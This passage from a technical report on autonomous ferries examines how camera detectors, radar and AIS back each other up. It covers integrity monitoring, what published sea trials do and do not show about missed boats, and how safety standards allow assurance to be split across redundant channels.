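The sum covers the distances in a 9-minute test window. The two probability curves come from that window and from an 18-minute reference window, with a 10-minute offset between them. A large g means the reference curve no longer fits the test data. Either of two detectors can raise the alarm. One assumes the distances follow a bell curve, and the other estimates the curve's shape from the data.

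The moving windows allow for normal changes in the radar position's accuracy, which depends on the shape of the shore and the quality of the chart. In the recording, the distances became less scattered over the first 20 minutes and then suddenly more scattered at about 35 minutes, although the GNSS had no fault. A monitor with a fixed definition of normal could have raised a false alarm.

The radar and GNSS data came from sea trials in the South Funen Archipelago in March 2021. The detection delays mentioned earlier, 5.8 and 9 minutes, come from one run with a simulated GNSS error. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 different starting times for the error. They also used such simulations to choose the window lengths, so delays on a new route may be longer.

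The thresholds are set to allow one false alarm a year, or one in about 6.4 million samples. A week of recording would contain only about 122,000 samples, so a short trial can't confirm that rate.

A test that compares two moving windows also misses a constant error that began before both, because both contain it. A camera monitor built this way would not detect a lens that was already dirty when the ferry left port, so it should also compare the detector's rates with fixed rates from trials.

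In *The navigation problem sensor fusion has to solve*, Dimitrios Dagdilelis, one of the researchers, describes the aim as a second line of defence that looks for the effects of an attack across several instruments. An earlier paper from the same project, *Analysing Cyber-resiliency of a Marine Navigation System using Behavioural Relations* (2021), examined which faults such comparisons can reveal near the coast and what computer vision could add. It found that the comparisons can reveal every fault it considered when only one occurs at a time, as well as several combinations of faults. This analysis shows whether a fault is detectable in principle, but not how quickly or with how many false alarms.

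### Integrity monitoring on today's bridges

Many ships already run simpler consistency checks. Under the International Maritime Organization's standard for integrated navigation systems, resolution MSC.252(83), the system should compare independent sources and check that data are valid and values are plausible in size. If one workstation receives both radar and AIS targets, it should be able to link them "for mutual monitoring".

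When a sensor fails, the system should raise an alert, indicate an alternative and avoid sudden changes in its control commands. The standard calls for approved backups for position, heading, speed, radar and the chart database, but not for cameras.

IMO's *Amendments to Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* apply to equipment installed from 1 July 2020. The international standard IEC 61924-2 (IEC, 2021) sets out the test methods and required results. The agenda in InterManager's *IMO Sub Committee on Navigation Communications and Search and Rescue* (2026) includes standards for advanced receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, in which a satellite receiver checks the signals from different satellites against one another.

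These rules suit quantities such as heading, where two sources each give a number. When the camera misses a motorboat, it gives no number to compare, so a system could pass all these checks without counting the camera's misses.

A trial on the Baltic ferry *Megastar* came closer to monitoring a camera detector. Malkamäki (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Vessel Navigation*, lists monitoring sensor integrity as one motive for the project, which used AIS to verify camera detections. Camera bearings were within 2 degrees of AIS bearings, though the comparison used only six samples. The project excluded real-time operation and reported results on accuracy, not alerts.

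### What a quiet monitor can't rule out

The monitor can count a camera miss only if another channel has detected the object. In the road data from Cao and colleagues, the camera and lidar both found 37.8% of objects, the lidar alone found 22.4%, and both sensors missed 31.2%. A monitor using the lidar as its reference would therefore put the camera's miss rate at 22.4/(37.8 + 22.4), or 37%. The true rate was 54%, because it includes the objects that both sensors missed.

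The monitor also cannot detect failures that affect only objects the camera alone can detect. Suppose a software update makes the detector miss every plastic kayak but leaves its performance on ships and buoys unchanged. The kayaks have no AIS, no chart entry and no usable radar echo, so they never appear on the monitor's list. If the builder thought before the voyage that there was a 5% chance of such a fault, the chance is still 5% after a thousand hours in which the monitor flags nothing, because it would have flagged nothing with or without the fault.

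A fogged lens is different because it also affects the detection of listed objects. In the example, the healthy detector is several billion times more likely than the failing one to produce 18 hits and 2 misses.

Errors shared by the reference channels are harder to interpret. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) notes that several faulty components can give wrong results that agree with one another. For example, if interference shifts both the ferry's GNSS position and the positions in AIS reports, the reported positions can still line up with the ships in the camera image.

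A monitor can also raise no alarm because it has nothing to compare. On an empty sea at night, the disagreement score can stay at zero for hours while the lens ices over. The display should show the number of recent comparisons and the time since the last one, so that nobody takes a zero score as evidence that the camera is working.

For objects that only the camera can detect, a monitor can check the detector's internal signals. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) compares these signals with a second vision network's interpretation of the same image, and flags images where the two don't match. It reports 85% recall of people at a false-positive rate of 5%. The test didn't involve ships, but the method might help catch a missed kayak that is visible but unfamiliar to the detector. It can't help if salt on the lens hides the kayak from both networks.

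### False alerts and the ferry's response

False alerts matter because crews and operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. Dagdilelis cites a European analysis of navigation accidents in which alarm setup accounted for 41 of 594 contributing factors related to working methods.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) tested an anomaly detector for an autonomous vessel that judges one image at a time. In a small test with artificially added hazards, it flagged every hazard and about 4% of normal images. If the system checked an image every one or two seconds, it would raise a false flag about every 25 to 50 seconds. In the full system, an alert starts a fallback manoeuvre that continues until a person takes control, so false alerts this frequent would make the vessel unusable.

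Accumulating evidence reduces false alerts but delays detection. Raising the sequential test's threshold by 2.1 makes false alerts about eight times rarer, but the monitor then needs about one and a half more looks on average to detect the failing detector. The ferry can run simple checks while it waits. After two misses in a row, it could wash the lens, compare a second camera, or point a zoom camera at one of the missed ships.

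Once the monitor raises an alert, the software should stop treating the absence of a camera box as evidence of empty water, which in the existence update means setting the camera's detection probability close to zero. The software should still act on the boxes the camera produces, because a detector that misses most boats may be right about those it finds. Discarding all its output would also remove the remaining detections of kayaks.

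Slowing down gives the other channels more time to detect a hazard, but it may not be enough. Suppose that without the camera, the ferry can reliably detect a motorboat only within 500 m, and it needs 60 seconds to assess the boat and turn away. Their closing speed must then be no more than 16 knots. If the boat is heading towards the ferry at 8 knots, the ferry can also do 8, but if the boat is doing 15, the ferry has to slow to about 1 knot.

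The ferry may therefore need narrower operating limits as well, such as avoiding areas with many small craft or sailing only in daylight. Unlike an operator ashore who sees only images from the salt-covered camera, a human lookout on board can replace part of what the camera has lost. If no lookout is available, the ferry has to enter a fallback state.

Aslam and colleagues tested two such responses in a car park. In the first test, the camera detector mistook a poster of a car for a truck, while the lidar detector detected no vehicle. The monitor triggered an emergency stop when the poster entered the safety zone. In the second test, a separate monitor stopped the car for a person lying on the ground, a posture missing from the training data. The system recorded the scene, and after retraining, the detector recognised the person. The researchers reported no error rates and did not test the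 planned switch to a simpler, non-neural detector.

After a repair, the ferry needs evidence that the camera detector works before relying on it again. The IMO standard requires an operator to confirm the return to normal operation after a fallback. Five detections in a row of typical objects are about 1,800 times as likely from a healthy detector as from one that misses 80% of the time. But they are only about 19 times as likely as from one that misses half the time, so ruling out a partly cleaned lens takes a longer test.

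## Fused perception results from ship trials and voyages

Ships with autonomous navigation systems now carry cargo and passengers in Japan, Norway and Sweden. Data from these voyages could show how often a camera backed by radar still misses a boat in real traffic and weather, but so far the operators have mostly published distances, passenger numbers and certificates.

### What a useful trial report would contain

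If the ferry finishes a six-month trial, the trial report would need the following items to show how well the ferry's channels back each other up.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Number of encounters | To calculate how uncertain the miss rates are |
| Object types | Good results on large ships can mask poor results on motorboats |
| Weather, light and sea state | Results from fair weather may not hold in rain |
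| Range at first detection | A boat detected too late to avoid is effectively a miss |
| Misses, per channel and after fusion | To see what each channel adds and what fusion loses |
| False alarms, per channel and after fusion | A detector that marks everything never misses |
| Source of the true positions | Without one, objects that every channel missed go uncounted |

Tr
ials need to count misses after fusion separately because fusion software can also lose boats. Suppose the camera misses 8 motorboats and the radar misses 6, including 2 that the camera also missed. If 5 boats are absent from the fused picture, the software discarded 3 that at least one sensor had detected.

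### Completing a voyage, avoiding collisions and detecting objects

Accounts of trials often merge the claims that the ship completed its voyage, that it avoided collisions, and that its perception system detected what it should. A ship can cross an empty sea with a broken camera, and it can pass an undetected motorboat safely because the boat's driver steers clear or their paths never cross.

Suppose the ferry meets 100 boats and fails to detect 5 of them. If one in 50 undetected boats would be in a collision, the ferry has a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of avoiding one. So even a ferry that misses one boat in twenty would probably have no collisions in 100 encounters.

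The accounts of two early voyages show only that the ships completed their trips. *milliAmpere* (Brekke, Eide and colleagues, 2022), a paper about a Norwegian research ferry, mentions that the Finnish car ferry *Falco* sailed fully autonomously between Parainen and Nauvo in 2018. The *Mayflower*, developed by IBM and the research organisation ProMare, later crossed the Atlantic without a human captain on board (Bogner, Steidel and Austel, 2025, *Leveraging Maritime Automation for Efficient and Sustainable Port Maintenance*). Neither paper reports how many vessels the ship met or failed to detect, and a ship in mid-Atlantic meets few small boats.

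A year after *Falco*'s crossing, Wright's *Intelligent Autonomous Ship Navigation using Multi-Sensor Modalities* called confidence in such systems premature because their safe and reliable performance "has yet to be proven". Bogner and colleagues still describe testing methods as a major challenge. They warn that distance sailed soon reaches its limits as a test and recommend choosing a representative range of normal and critical scenarios instead.

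### Japan's MEGURI2040 ships

The Nippon Foundation launched the Japanese programme MEGURI2040 in 2020 to bring autonomous ships into commercial service. In early 2022 the programme's 95 m container ship *Suzaku* made a 790 km round trip from Tokyo Bay (The Nippon Foundation, 2022). Riviera's *The incident-free, 790-km autonomous voyage set sail from Tokyo Bay* reports that the ship was fully autonomous for 99% of the 40-hour trip, made 107 avoidance manoeuvres on the outbound leg, and avoided up to 500 ships in total.

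The 107 manoeuvres suggest that the system detected a good deal of traffic, but they don't show how many vessels it missed or how many turns were responses to false alarms. The figure of 500 ships is an estimate that assumes each turn avoided several. The crew took over manually a few times in the remaining 1% of the voyage, which is about 24 minutes. The reasons for those takeovers would be more informative than the 99% figure because they could show whether the system had missed something.

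The *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, which carries trucks and trailers, made three autonomous voyages in trials that began in October 2023, while the crew kept up their normal navigation duties. MarineLink's *K Line Conducts 1,000 Mile Autonomous Voyage Trial* reports an average "system operation rate" of about 96% within the sea area set for the system. K Line says the system recognised its surroundings with high accuracy, but the 96% appears to measure the share of time the system was running. It would leave out the most important hours if the system was off mainly in fog.

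Detection results from this ship would be especially valuable. Its route between Kushiro and Hitachi is crowded with fishing boats and sometimes has thick fog, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026).

By 25 March 2026, all four ships in the programme's second stage had passed government inspection as autonomous vessels. One of them, the container ship *Genbu*, combines cameras with radar and entered commercial service on 30 January, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026). ClassNK, a Japanese classification society (an organisation that certifies ships), had certified *Genbu* as an autonomous ship four days earlier. MarineLink (2026) reported in April that the ship holds a ClassNK notation for its approved navigation system.

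The government inspection includes tests of whether the sensors and route planners work properly, so inspectors may have seen detection results that the public hasn't. But outsiders can't tell from a pass whether the ship had to detect a kayak, or at what range. The public demonstration of the ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* was an easier test than detecting a kayak. Science Japan describes the ferry crossing calm water, detecting a ship ahead and changing its route.

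Japan's transport ministry plans to analyse data from the four ships as it prepares for full commercial use by about 2030. If it publishes encounters and misses for each sensor, the data could provide much of the evidence now lacking.

### milliAmpere, MF Estelle and Yara Birkeland

The five-metre research ferry *milliAmpere* in Trondheim has the most useful public record of these ships. The Autoferry dataset, described earlier, contains nine scenarios, each with two target boats drawn from a group of three: a leisure craft, a research vessel and a jet boat. Readers can work out from the data when each sensor first detected a boat and when the sensor lost it.

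The dataset meets most of the checklist but is very small, with only 18 boat passages recorded on two partly cloudy days in May 2021. Even if at least one sensor detected the boat in every passage, and the passages were independent, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 15%. Some scenarios test a shared cause of failure. In one, the research vessel blocks the view of every sensor on the ferry's roof because the leisure craft starts directly behind it.

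Brekke and colleagues report a detection performance above 0.75 for *milliAmpere*'s daylight cameras, about the same as for its lidar, and say the cameras can detect boats farther away. The 0.75 figure is probably a rate per measurement, so it doesn't translate directly into misses per encounter. In a part of the fjord without moored boats, adding camera bearings to lidar made tracking more accurate and reduced the time that boats went untracked.

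However, the ferry's basic autonomy system tracked obstacles with radar and lidar, not cameras. Up to that paper, the ferry's larger successor, *milliAmpere2*, had also used radar and lidar in every test where the system used the tracks to control the ferry. Those tests provide little evidence about a neural camera detector backed by radar.

In autumn 2022, *milliAmpere2* carried the public for three weeks. *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry* (Alsos, Saghafian and colleagues, 2024) reports almost 500 trips and more than 1,500 passengers, though slides by Smogeli for the software company Zeabuz give 400 crossings. Each crossing was 100 m long, so 500 trips cover about 50 km. The researchers mainly studied how far passengers and safety operators trusted the ferry and how safe they felt, which doesn't show whether the ferry detected every kayak.

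Zeabuz also developed the autonomy system for *MF Estelle*, a passenger ferry that entered service in Stockholm in 2023. Vision Systems Design's *Norwegian Maritime Company Develops Autonomous Ferry* reported a goal of moving entirely to remote supervision by the end of 2024. Inspenet's later article, *Swedish Autonomous Ferry Triumphs in Remote Operation Test*, describes an operator in Trondheim overriding the ferry's speed during a test crossing. It attributes the crossing's safety to real-time obstacle detection but gives no detection rates.

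The container ship *Yara Birkeland* has sailed much farther. Yara, the fertiliser company that uses it, counted 175 voyages in about two years on an 11-nautical-mile route, or roughly 1,900 nautical miles in total. Many of those voyages can't have been autonomous, because the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023, about a year after it entered service. Three crew members still supervised the ship from on board when Yara made the count.

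More recently, three ships have begun sailing without a chief engineer on board, according to the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Kongsberg Maritime says the ships in the trial are *Yara Birkeland* and the electric barges *Marit* and *Therese*. A chief engineer looks after the machinery, so moving that job ashore doesn't show that cameras and radar can replace a lookout.

The 2025 study *Maritime object tracking from a commercial vessel* combined data from two radars and 12 cameras on a large working ship on the Norwegian coast. The results suggest that the tracker kept following objects when one type of sensor lost them. But the researchers had no independent record of which objects were there, so they couldn't count those that both radar and cameras missed.

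### HD Hyundai, Avikus and the unmanned-bridge study

Avikus, the autonomous navigation company of the South Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, makes HiNAS Control. The Norwegian classification society DNV issued a design verification report for the system in September 2023. Such a report covers a system's design and doesn't measure how many boats the system misses at sea.

HD Hyundai also demonstrated a different navigation system near Long Beach, California, with the defence company Anduril. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes a test in October 2026 that lasted about 3.5 hours and included mission changes and responses to system failures. Anduril's software includes sensor fusion, but the companies' published results don't include what it detected or missed.

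In June 2026 Avikus, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the shipowner Polaris Shipping and the American classification society ABS agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge". According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), officers would leave the bridge of a very large ore carrier only in defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passages. Polaris will supply data on operations and human response times, Avikus will define the technical requirements, the shipbuilder will identify changes to the ship, and ABS will review safety and regulation. The partners plan to publish the results.

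The announced tasks don't include measuring missed detections, although ABS's safety analysis could require it. Missed detections matter because the judgment that conditions are low-risk would depend partly on the ship's sensors. If camera and radar both miss a yacht, the water looks empty, which helps justify leaving the bridge unmanned.

The study would also need the range at which the system first detects small craft. Suppose the ore carrier is doing 14 knots and its radar detects a nearly stationary ten-metre yacht at 3.4 nautical miles, the minimum detection range in the IMO standard for calm, clear conditions. The ship would reach the yacht in under 15 minutes. If an officer needs ten minutes to return to the bridge and understand the situation, that leaves less than five to turn a ship more than 300 m long. In a heavy swell, the system may detect the yacht later and would then have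 to act without waiting for the officer.

The evidence should cover yachts and fishing boats at night, in rain and in ocean swell, with their positions recorded independently. It should also record false alarms, because an officer called back to the bridge every hour gains little from leaving it. Small craft are rare in mid-ocean, so the partners would probably need to combine passive recordings from many ships with staged passes by test boats.

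### What the programmes have published

The table compares the public results. Where it has a gap, the company may have data, but outsiders can't use them to judge the system.

| Ship or programme | Published | What it supports | Missing from the public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Falco*, 2018 | One autonomous transit | Voyage completed | Encounters and detection results |
| *Mayflower* | One Atlantic crossing | Voyage completed | Encounters and detection results |
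| *Suzaku*, 2022 | Time under autonomy, avoidance manoeuvres | Voyage completed, ships avoided | Misses, false alarms, reasons for takeovers |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Operation rate, inspection passed | Voyages completed, ships avoided | Misses by sensor, boat type and weather |
| *Genbu*, *Olympia Dream Seto*, *Mikage* | Routes, inspections passed | System approved for service | Pass criteria and detection results |
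| *milliAmpere* | Detections by sensor, true positions | Perception of three boats in fair weather | Bad weather, kayaks, a large sample |
| *milliAmpere2* | Trips, passengers, opinions | Voyages completed | Encounters and misses in the public trial |
| *MF Estelle* | Passenger service, remote-operation test | Voyages completed | Encounters and detection results |
| *Yara Birkeland* | Voyages, containers, crew size | Voyages completed | Number of autonomous voyages, detection results |
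| HD Hyundai and Avikus | Design verification, 3.5-hour demonstration | Design reviewed, functions demonstrated | Encounters and detection results |

The NavEYE study, described earlier, went further than most of these programmes by publishing matching accuracy and position errors from a working ship, but it didn't report joint misses per encounter either.

### Navigation software in 55 simulated scenarios

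In 2026 the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN tested the navigation software Voyager AI, made by Robosys, in 55 traffic scenarios defined by DNV. The scenarios include head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more ships, according to MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026). MARIN added scenarios with fishing vessels, dense traffic based on AIS data, and randomly generated encounters.

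MARIN scored whether the software's decisions were safe, predictable and in line with the collision regulations. The scores don't measure perception, because a simulator has every ship's position and can pass it straight to the navigation software without a camera detector. Testing decisions separately helps locate faults, because if the software steers into a ship whose position it was given, the fault is in the decision software.

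The article says that MARIN obtained performance scores but doesn't give them. Its headline says "validates", but the text says MARIN's testbed can validate such systems only "once mature".

Testers could use the same scenarios to study the effects of poor perception, for example by withholding a ship's position until it is 500 m away. That would show how often a late detection leads to a collision, but not how often late detections happen at sea.

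### What crewed trials can reveal

A crewed trial with few small boats provides little evidence about rare joint misses, in which every sensor misses the same boat. If the ferry meets 40 small boats and its sensors jointly miss 1% of such boats, there is a 67% chance that the trial contains no joint miss. Hundreds of uneventful crossings don't help if most involve no small boat.

Crew intervention can also make missed detections harder to find. An officer who sees a motorboat early may turn before anyone can tell whether the system would have detected it in time. If nobody records why the officer turned, the trial report shows only a safe passage and perhaps a brief period of manual control.

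The crew can also supply some of the missing evidence. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Electronic Outlook* (2019) compared electronic and human lookouts, and a ferry trial could do the same. A lookout who couldn't see the system's screen would log every boat they saw, and analysts would later check which sensors had detected each one. The lookout would miss some boats too, especially in fog, so the trial would still need test boats with GPS loggers.

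A fair argument for sea trials is that recorded datasets also have a serious gap. When the ferry turns to avoid a track, it changes what its sensors detect next. *Multi-Sensor Tracking for Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, a Norwegian doctoral thesis, points out that this makes it difficult to verify a complete system on recordings. Suppose a delay between camera and radar causes a false second track whenever the ferry turns. The ferry may turn again to avoid the false track and make the error worse, which a recording from a ship on a steady course would never show.

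Researchers have tested such loops on the water with a few boats. In *Experimental validation of camera-based maritime collision avoidance for autonomous urban passenger ferries*, Helgesen, Thyri and colleagues (2023) used camera-based tracking for collision avoidance, and the thesis reports a test of a camera-only system with a single target. In *Autonomous Marine Collision Avoidance With Sensor Fusion of AIS and Radar*, Hem, Brekke and colleagues (2024) used a six-metre craft and two target vessels. Their tracker gave the collision-avoidance software good enough information to act safely and follow the regulations in those encounters.

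Trials can also show how a control method handles an unplanned fault, which a dataset of camera images and radar echoes can't. During one *milliAmpere* experiment, a thruster failed, and Brekke and colleagues report that the control method coped.

These results justify sea trials even with few encounters. A fault that appears in one crossing out of 20 would show up about 25 times in 500 crossings, so a trial of that size is very likely to reveal it. But the same trial probably won't reveal a joint miss that happens once in 10,000 encounters.

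## Whether backing by other channels reduces the proof asked of the camera detector

A builder whose ferry has a certified radar, an AIS receiver and an up-to-date chart may argue that the camera detector doesn't have to be very good, because the ship rarely depends on it alone. If the argument works, it reduces the detector's assurance burden, which is the amount and strictness of evidence the builder must supply before the ship may rely on it for safety. The argument runs as follows:

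1. Another channel covers the same hazard.
2. That channel fails for different reasons.
3. When the channels disagree, arbitration lets the correct one prevail.
4. The builder has adequate evidence for the backing channel and the fusion software.
5. The camera detector may therefore meet a weaker target.

The conclusion is reasonable if all four premises hold. But they can hold for a container ship and fail for a kayak, so the builder has to make the argument separately for each hazard.

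### How much testing a second channel could save

Suppose the authorities accept one undetected vessel in 1,000 encounters. The ferry misses a vessel when the camera misses it and the radar misses it too, so

joint miss rate = camera miss rate × share of the camera's misses that the radar also misses

The smaller that share, the more vessels the camera may miss. The last column gives the number of encounters, all without a camera miss, needed to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets its target.

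| Share of the camera's misses that the radar also misses | Miss rate allowed for the camera | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no backing) | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 19% (the earlier joint-miss example) | 0.5% | 570 |
| 2% (the same sensors, if independent) | 5% | 60 |

The saving in the last row mostly disappears, because the builder also has to show that the share is only 2%. That takes about 150 camera misses, with the radar detecting the boat every time. At one camera miss in 20 encounters, collecting them takes 3,000 encounters, as many as the builder would need to test the camera without any backing. Retraining the network may change which boats it misses, and the builder would then have to measure the share again.

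A cheaper method is to test the radar in the worst conditions the ferry may sail in. Let m be the radar's miss rate in the hardest kind of encounter that the operating limits allow. In Littlewood and Miller's model, with θ_A for the camera's miss rate in a given kind of encounter and θ_B for the radar's, θ_B never exceeds m. The joint miss rate is then

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ m × E[θ_A]

where E[θ_A] is the camera's average miss rate. This bound holds even if both sensors do badly in the same weather. It does assume that the builder has described the encounters in enough detail that nothing else makes both sensors miss the same boat.

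If m is 10%, the camera is allowed to miss 1% of vessels. The builder could demonstrate the radar's figure with about 30 passes by a test boat in the worst permitted weather, and the camera's with about 300 ordinary encounters, provided neither test produces a miss. The total is about 330 encounters instead of 3,000, but the combined confidence may be as low as 90%, because either test could give a misleading result.

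The reduction shrinks or disappears if the builder has misjudged the worst case. In the bad conditions of the joint-miss example, the radar misses 30.5% of vessels. A ferry sailing in those conditions needs a camera that misses no more than 0.33%, which takes about 900 encounters to show. For a kayak that returns no usable echo, m is 100% and the radar does not reduce the proof needed from the camera.

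Channels with separate hardware can still fail for the same reason. If radar tracks or AIS reports supplied the camera detector's training labels, the detector may have learned to ignore the boats that those channels miss.

### Arbitration and the evidence it needs

Radar can make up for a camera miss only if the ferry will act on radar alone. If the ferry needs two reports before it acts, the camera would need a lower miss rate than it would without radar, although it could be allowed more false alarms.

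If the ship acts on a report from any one channel, the false alarms of all the channels add up. An operator's limit of one needless manoeuvre a week, for example, would then cover the camera and the radar combined. Backing of this kind can therefore allow the camera detector to miss more boats but require it to raise fewer false alarms.

Using an existence probability avoids these fixed rules, but a tracker that overestimates the camera's detection probability can delete a good radar track, as in the earlier fog example. A builder who accepts lower performance from the detector therefore still has to measure that performance by distance, light and type of boat.

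### Evidence for the radar and the fusion software

Radar has an advantage because, as Rylander and colleagues point out, it has well-defined IMO performance requirements, so operators can expect a certain level of performance. Independent bodies also check the equipment. For example, DNV's *EC-Type Examination Certificate (Module B)* covers 19 Furuno radar models under the EU's marine equipment directive.

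A radar's certificate is evidence of its performance only for the objects and conditions in the standard. The smallest vessel in the IMO's detection figures is a ten-metre boat in calm, clear weather, so a certified radar may miss a kayak even in those conditions.

The fusion software needs its own evidence, because every channel's results pass through it. If it drops one good track in 200, the ferry misses about 0.5% of vessels even with two perfect sensors, five times the target in the example. Learned fusion may not produce a separate radar result to fall back on, in which case the builder has no independent backing channel to cite.

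### Relief for five hazards

| Hazard | What can back the camera | Main gap | Relief for the camera detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container ship | Radar and AIS | Directions in which the radar's view is blocked | Large, for detection |
| Fibreglass motorboat | Radar | Rain, waves, weak echoes | Some, within tested limits |
| Person in the water | Usually nothing | Too small for radar | None |
| Charted buoy | Radar and chart | The buoy may have moved | Some, for detection |
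| Lights and shapes | AIS status, if sent and correct | Radar can't show them | Little or none |

The case for asking less proof of the camera detector is strongest when the target is a container ship. The IMO standard requires radar to detect a large ship at 11 nautical miles. Echo power falls with roughly the fourth power of distance, so the echo at 3 nautical miles is about 180 times as strong as at 11. AIS adds a second backing channel.

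People who watch ship traffic around Norwegian petroleum installations divide the work similarly. Participants at a 2022 workshop described by DNV agreed that radar was the tool for detection and AIS for identification. Radar still has gaps where a mast blocks the beam or one ship hides another. The builder should check whether the mast also blocks the camera.

For the fibreglass motorboat, how much radar can reduce the proof required of the camera detector depends on the weather. In the earlier example, the ferry needs a track by the time the boat is 930 m away. A boat that radar can just detect at 3.4 miles returns an echo about 2,000 times as strong at 930 m, so the radar should detect it easily on a calm, dry day. Detection is uncertain in rough seas, in heavy rain, and for boats that reflect much less than the IMO's standard target. Any reduction should apply only to boats and weather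 that the builder has tested.

A person in the water usually has no AIS and returns no usable radar echo, so the ship depends on the camera alone to detect them. At 200 m, a head 25 cm wide covers only about 4 pixels in the ferry's camera, and at 15 knots the ferry travels that distance in 26 seconds. Even a very good detector may not be enough at that speed. A thermal camera could help, but its detector would probably be a neural network too, so the builder would need evidence for two networks. Spray could also blind both cameras.

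Some ferries face this hazard in normal service. *Testing of RBAT on specific cases of MASS concepts* (2022), a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, describes a concept for small uncrewed ferries in Oslo, on a 1.3 km route across water popular with kayakers, paddle boarders and swimmers. The ferries would take 39 seconds to cover 100 m at their planned speed of 5 knots, and slowing down helps more here than adding radar.

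Classification is harder still. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) gives the example of telling a fishing buoy from a person in the water. It found cameras the most suitable for this, so an operator ashore would depend on cameras alone.

Near a charted buoy, the ferry could hit the buoy or run aground in the shallows it marks. Radar can back the camera in finding the buoy, and the chart gives its colour and shape. The chart and the ferry's position are the main safeguards against grounding, and the camera backs them. If the builder also uses camera sightings of buoys to catch errors in satellite position, that use needs its own evidence, because the chart can't back the camera when the camera is being used to check the chart.

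Lights and shapes show what a vessel is doing and whether it can manoeuvre. For example, a vessel that can't steer hoists two black balls by day and shows two red lights, one above the other, at night. Under the collision regulations, the ferry must keep out of its way. Radar may track this vessel perfectly without revealing its status. AIS has a status field, but the crew sets it by hand and may forget to change it.

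When a tug tows a barge 300 m behind it, for example, radar may show two separate vessels with open water between them. To signal that the tow is more than 200 m long, the tug shows a diamond shape by day and three white masthead lights in a vertical line at night. A ferry that doesn't recognise these signals could steer between the tug and the barge and hit the towline.

The ferry's wide-angle camera can't resolve the shapes at a useful distance. On larger vessels the shapes must be at least 0.6 m across, a width that spans 2 pixels at 1 km. The ship would need a zoom camera and a classifier trained on shapes and lights. Øie and colleagues warn that a wrong classification, such as taking a fishing vessel for a cargo ship, may be more dangerous than no classification, because neither the software nor the operator detects the mistake.

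Making the ferry keep clear of every vessel would reduce the need for classification, but constant avoidance can confuse other crews because the collision regulations often require a vessel with right of way to hold its course and speed. It is better to set separate targets for detecting a vessel and for recognising its status, and to let backing from other channels lower only the detection target.

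### Splitting an integrity level between two channels

Other industries have formal rules for this kind of reduction. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Ordinary quality management (QM) applies where no ASIL is needed.

The standard lets engineers decompose a requirement, which means assigning it to two independent elements that may each meet a lower grade. It allows three ways of splitting a grade D requirement:

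| One element | The other element |
|---|---|
| C | A |
| B | B |
| D | QM |

The split is allowed only if each element can meet the original safety requirement by itself. Engineers must also analyse failures that could affect both elements and show that the two are sufficiently independent, so two copies of the same software don't normally qualify. Integration and testing of the combined system stay at the original grade, and the targets for random hardware failures don't change.

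Ships don't use these grades, but the conditions apply well to the ferry, which must detect other vessels in time to avoid them. The camera and radar can each meet this requirement alone for a container ship, so the builder could conceivably split it between them. If the radar meets the full requirement by itself, the camera could even have the QM role. The radar can't meet the requirement for a kayak, so the builder can't split it in that case.

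IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar but more limited rule. It uses four safety integrity levels. Each level sets a range for the failure rate and rules for the design, as slides by Lundteigen explain. Two elements that each qualify for the same level against systematic faults can together qualify for the next level up if they are sufficiently independent. Engineers may use this step only once, so they can't build a level 3 function from level 1 sensors.

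Both standards are poorly suited to missed boats. A camera network can miss an unfamiliar kayak, and a radar can receive no echo from it, while both are working as designed, with no broken part or coding error. For cars, a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such performance limits, and it has no table for splitting grades. It is also unclear how a trained network would earn even a low grade under rules written mainly for code that engineers write and review.

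### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a way to claim credit for a second channel without measuring how often the two fail together. They considered systems with a complex channel A and a channel B simple enough that it might contain no design faults, in which case it would never fail in operation.

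Let p be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and q the probability that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system doesn't fail. If B is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails every time A does. Therefore

probability that both fail ≤ p × q

Unlike two failure rates, A's probability of failure and B's probability of imperfection can be multiplied, because whether B is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. A difficult demand therefore can't cause both A's failure and B's imperfection.

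An assessor never knows p and q exactly, and doubts about them can be linked, since both teams may have worked from the same wrong requirement, for example. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term C, the probability of a shared mistake that defeats the whole argument, which makes the result roughly C + p × q.

On the ferry, A would be the camera detector and B the radar. For kayaks the radar is certainly imperfect, even if its tracking software has no faults, because some kayaks return no usable echo. So q = 1, the bound is p, and the camera needs as much evidence as it would without radar.

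The argument is more likely to succeed with a narrower claim, for example that the radar never fails to track a large steel ship within 3 miles, in light rain and moderate seas, with nothing blocking the beam. If an assessor puts the chance that this claim is false at 5%, and the camera misses 1% of such ships, the joint miss rate is at most 0.05%. Allowing another 0.1% for a shared mistake, such as a land mask that wrongly removes detections from both sensors, raises the total to 0.15%, and improving either sensor can't bring it below 0.1%.

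The assessor's 5% is a judgement. Testing can't prove perfection, though short trials can disprove it. The claim of perfection has to rest mainly on analysis of the software and on the radar's large margin of signal strength, and the ferry has to stay within the limits of that claim.

### What the MASS Code requires

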